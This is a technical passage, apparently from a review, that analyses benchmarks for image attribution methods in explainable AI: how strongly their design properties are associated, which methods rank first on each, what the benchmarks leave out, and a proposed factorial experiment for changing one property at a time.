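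The associations remain strong after each change, but their ranking by strength has little significance. Reclassifying the 25-pixel images of Ross and colleagues alone makes one perfect association imperfect and another perfect. The values 0.91 and 0.69 also depend on treating signed answers as a separate category, which has only one member. If signed answers count as ordinary multivalue answers, the values are 0.90 and 0.60.

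### How much sixteen benchmarks can show

The link between type and position is unlikely to be due to chance. If the six "predefined" labels were assigned at random to the sixteen benchmarks, V would reach 0.88 in only 23 of the 8,008 possible assignments, or 0.3%. However, the benchmarks are not independent. Four of the five with real images are mosaics of photographs, and two of those four extend earlier mosaics. If the four count as one benchmark, V falls to 0.80, and a random assignment would reach that value about 4% of the time.

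High values of V arise more easily when properties have many categories. Assigning the measures to the benchmarks at random would give a V of about 0.45 with the ground-truth value (the root mean square over all possible assignments), because the table has sixteen cells for only sixteen benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues linked two properties in their diagram whenever V was above 0.4, so a link near that cut-off may be due to chance.

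Some of the strongest associations follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, a mosaic of photographs can't have a background or random positions. A reusable test is built from the user's own data, which for most users means photographs.

Type, position and background could combine in 18 ways, but only six occur among the sixteen. Three of the missing twelve combine random positions with no background, which is close to a contradiction. Someone could build the other nine, such as simple shapes in fixed places on a textured background.

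### Benchmarks the review left out

XAI-TRIS, the tetromino benchmark of Clark and colleagues, does that in three of its four tasks. The table classifies it and two other benchmarks missing from the review: the shapes that Domeniconi and colleagues drew on picture-book scenes, and IDSDS, for which Hesse and colleagues deleted patches of ImageNet photographs. XAI-TRIS has two rows because its shapes move in the fourth task.

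| Benchmark | Element | Position | Background | Definition | Value | Reusable | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-TRIS, fixed shapes | simple | predefined | compositional | identity | binary | no | distribution and spatial |
| XAI-TRIS, moved shapes | simple | random | compositional | identity | binary | no | distribution and spatial |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | simple | random | compositional | identity | binary | no | statistical |
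| IDSDS | real | predefined | none | interventions | multivalue | yes | statistical |

Classifying the evaluation by Domeniconi and colleagues as "statistical" is a judgement, because they used cosine similarity, which is a correlation calculated without subtracting the averages.

All twelve binary answers in the review's table go with spatial measures, but this pattern does not hold once four more rows are added. XAI-TRIS scores a binary mask by the earth mover's distance as well as by the share of attribution inside it, and Domeniconi and colleagues use only cosine similarity. With the four rows included, V for ground-truth value and measure drops from 0.91 to 0.69, or to 0.75 if XAI-TRIS is classified by its spatial measure. The designers paired masks with spatial measures out of habit rather than because masks require it.

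The associations between image properties weaken less. The association between position and background falls from 1.00 to 0.91 because of the fixed tetrominoes, and that between type and position falls from 0.88 to 0.82. The association between type and reusability stays at 1.00. IDSDS uses single photographs, not mosaics, but has the same three image properties as the mosaics because its 16 patches lie in fixed cells and fill the picture. The scheme therefore can't distinguish pieces of one photograph from a grid of several, although a collage is a more unusual input for the network than an ordinary scene.

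Another pattern in the review is that no reusable benchmark has a background. The planted triggers of Casper and colleagues don't fit this pattern. People can paste these patches into their own photographs, in varying positions, so the test is reusable and has a compositional background.

### Why rankings are hard to compare

To find out how one property affects a ranking, one would ideally compare benchmarks that differ only in that property. The sixteen benchmarks form 120 pairs, and nine of these differ in a single property once the swapped definitions in the table are corrected. Five of the nine compare simple with complex elements, and four compare a uniform with a compositional background. No pair isolates position, the use of photographs, reusability, the definition or value of the correct answer, or the measure. Any mosaic of photographs differs from any benchmark with random positions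 in at least four properties.

This makes it hard to find the cause of a conflicting result. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected networks that are built to explain themselves to beat methods applied to an ordinary network afterwards. The results from *FunnyBirds* fit this expectation, but those from the mosaics of Fresz and colleagues don't. The reviewers suspect that mosaics only give a reliable answer when the network is very accurate. They may be right, but any of several other differences could also explain the conflict. The two benchmarks differ in six of the seven properties, and for the seventh, the measure, they use the same name for different things. The *FunnyBirds* result also comes from BagNet, which Fresz and colleagues did not test.

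The next table gives the leading method on eight of the sixteen benchmarks and on two that the review left out. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by a person, such as "dog", influences a class. It does not produce a map.

| Benchmark | Year | Images | Leading method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim, contrast between models | 2019 | objects pasted into scenes | TCAV, then Grad-CAM |
| Yang and Kim, comparisons between inputs | 2019 | the same | Grad-CAM and Gradient |
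| Arras and colleagues | 2020 | solids on a grey surface | LRP |
| Arias-Duart and colleagues | 2021 | mosaics | Grad-CAM, in 8 of 12 combinations |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2021 | altered photographs | SHAP |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | 2022 | circles and squares | LRP with mixed rules |
| *FunnyBirds* | 2023 | drawn birds | BagNet; Integrated Gradients among general methods |
| Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover | 2023 | shapes on textures | Guided Backprop |
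| Fresz and colleagues, precision | 2024 | mosaics | LIME with ResNet50, but fifth with VGG11 |
| XAI-TRIS | 2023 | tetrominoes in noise | none in every case |
| IDSDS | 2024 | photographs | BagNet; Integrated Gradients with a random baseline among general methods |

Seven different methods rank first across the eight reviewed benchmarks, if Yang and Kim's benchmark is judged by its contrast between models. Part of this disagreement arises because the benchmarks tested different methods. The sixteen benchmarks tested 32 methods in total, but each tested about eight on average, and 13 of the methods appeared in a single benchmark. TCAV and BagNet are among those 13, so no other reviewed benchmark could have confirmed or contradicted their wins.

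Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also found that certain methods never came first, and they take this as a possible sign of unreliability, but the evidence for that is weak. If each benchmark compared eight equally good methods, a method included in nine benchmarks would have a 30% chance of never coming first. A method could also come second every time, which would make it a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which benchmark resembles their own problem.

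### Properties the scheme lacks

The mosaic evaluations by Arias-Duart and colleagues and by Fresz and colleagues are classified the same way on all seven properties, yet Grad-CAM scores best on the first and LIME scores best on part of the second. The difference must come from something these properties don't record.

The network may be one of the properties that affect which method scores best. Domeniconi and colleagues scored the same methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks, and a different method scored highest on each. DeepLIFT came first on VGG11 with 0.54 but close to last on a transformer, Swin-Tiny, with 0.07. On each of the other three networks, a different class activation map sharpened with RefineCAM came first. They used their own measure, ARCC, which doesn't compare attributions with a known correct answer, so a low score may partly reflect how the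 network reacts to altered images.

Hesse and colleagues found that IDSDS scores were higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lowest on a vision transformer, but the methods kept roughly the same order. Scores also fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 to 152 layers, and rose for every method tested on a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. If one attribution method scores 0.25 on one network and another scores 0.20 on a different network, that is therefore weak evidence that the first method is better.

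How attribution methods compare also depends on whether the network was trained or built by hand. Integrated Gradients did much worse than a sampled SHAP on one of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks, but about as well on the trained version.

Benchmark designers also have to choose the layer at which to compute a class activation map. Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients on mosaics disappears when both are computed at the same depth. The layer also sets the map's resolution. Domeniconi and colleagues give 56 × 56 cells as an example for an early layer, far more than the last layer has. Coarse maps suit large targets, and on IDSDS, class activation maps did slightly better when Hesse and colleagues divided the photographs into fewer, larger patches.

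Negative values need their own column because benchmarks treat them in at least three ways. Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, Clark and colleagues take absolute values, and IDSDS sums the signed values. Suppose patch A has two pixels with attributions of 3 and −2, and patch B has two with 2 and 0. Patch A totals 3, 5 and 1 under the three rules, while patch B always totals 2, so A ranks above B under the first two rules and below it under the third.

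Keeping or dropping the signs in attribution maps changed how methods ranked. Dropping them lowered the scores of the better methods on IDSDS, while the usual deletion test favoured maps without signs. Hesse and colleagues then recomputed the map after every deletion instead of using one map throughout, and three signed maps, including Integrated Gradients, moved to the top. They suggest that signs matter more when the altered image is still close to the one the map explains.

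The scheme also doesn't record which question about the class a map is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort these questions along two axes. A map can explain a class on its own ("Why husky?") or in contrast to another ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and either kind of question can be about a single class or a group such as dogs. They point out that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to distinguishing a dog from a cat. A single mask of the animal can't be used to distinguish the maps that answer these two questions.

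For contrasts, Elisha and colleagues propose a deletion measure:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

The map explains why the network prefers class $B$ to class $A$. The image $x_\alpha$ has the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels with the highest attribution removed, where $\alpha$ ranges from 10% to 90%, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the network's probabilities for the two classes. Suppose a network prefers "husky" ($B$) to "shih-tzu" ($A$). If removing the marked pixels leaves "husky" at 0.2 and raises "shih-tzu" to 0.5, that step contributes the difference, 0.3. If the map marked features that all dogs share, both probabilities might fall to 0.1, and the step would contribute nothing. Because the measure blackens pixels, it has the usual problem of testing the network on unfamiliar images, although Elisha and colleagues report consistent trends with other fills.

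A benchmark may score an attribution map against a different model output from the one the map explains. Each logit belongs to one class, but softmax makes a class's probability depend on all the logits, so a map of the probability partly contrasts that class with the others. Hesse and colleagues found that almost every method scored lower on IDSDS when maps were computed after the softmax, and they recommend computing them before it. But IDSDS defines the correct answer as the drop in the logit, so even a faithful map of the probability would lose points.

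Sarpong and Commey list five choices behind any attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which altered images count as nearby, and what quantity is passed back through the network. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. Designing a benchmark also involves some of these choices, and if its reference image differs from the method's, the mismatch can cause a low score.

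### Changing one property at a time

Some researchers have varied single properties within one benchmark. Yang and Kim changed the size and location of the pasted objects and found that their model contrast score was robust to both. Lei You changed only the path along which DECAF reveals an image. The total response grew by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the final effect barely changed. The response more than quadrupled on pairs whose complete images got almost the same score from the network.

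IDSDS offers the fullest set of such comparisons. Hesse and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, and the rankings of the methods correlated at 0.996 or more. Rankings with 16 and 64 patches correlated at 0.90, and rankings with and without the extra training on images with missing patches correlated at 0.89. The correlation between IDSDS and *FunnyBirds*, which differ in images, regions and networks, is only 0.67. Single changes thus disturbed the ranking much less than a change of benchmark did, but it is unknown which of the differences between the benchmarks was responsible.

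An experiment could find out by crossing the properties. It would start with two classes of object and give each property two settings:

| Property | First setting | Second setting | New network needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | geometric shape | object cut from a photograph | yes |
| Position | fixed | anywhere | yes |
| Background | plain grey | photographs | yes |
| Architecture | convolutional network | vision transformer | yes |
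| Correct answer | mask | measured effect of removal | no |
| Signs | kept | dropped | no |
| Layer | pixels | late layer | no |

The first four properties give 16 designs, so training five networks for each would require 80 networks. Each design differs from four others in only one property, which makes 32 clean comparisons instead of the nine in the literature. Testing the last three properties would add little work, because the experimenter can rescore the same networks. As in *FunnyBirds*, some training images would have to lack the tested element. The experimenter would also score every map with several measures.

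It is hard to change one property while holding the others constant. Clark and colleagues compared fixed with moving tetrominoes, but the moving ones also rotated, stood out more from the background and consisted of blocks 4 pixels wide instead of 8. Before smoothing, the correct region covers 512 of the 4,096 pixels in the linear task and 64 in the task with moving shapes. A map with the same value everywhere would therefore put 12.5% of its attribution in that region in the first task and 1.6% in the second. The new experiment has to keep object size fixed so that chance levels don't change along with position.

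No design can fully avoid the problem of contrast. The same faint shape may be easy to find on grey and invisible on a photograph, so contrast and accuracy can't both be equal across the two backgrounds. Clark and colleagues chose to secure a minimum accuracy and suggest fixing the contrast as the alternative. Training at several contrasts would allow comparisons at equal contrast and at equal accuracy, but would require more networks.

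For each pair of neighbouring designs, the experimenter would compute the rank correlation between the two designs' orderings of the methods and compare it with the correlation between two training runs of the same design. If changing the background gives a correlation of 0.6 and retraining alone gives 0.95, the background affects the ordering. Crossing the settings also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. For example, Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline should do better on a plain grey background than on photographs, and the difference may be larger on one architecture than on the other. Comparing two benchmarks that differ in both background and architecture could not separate these effects.
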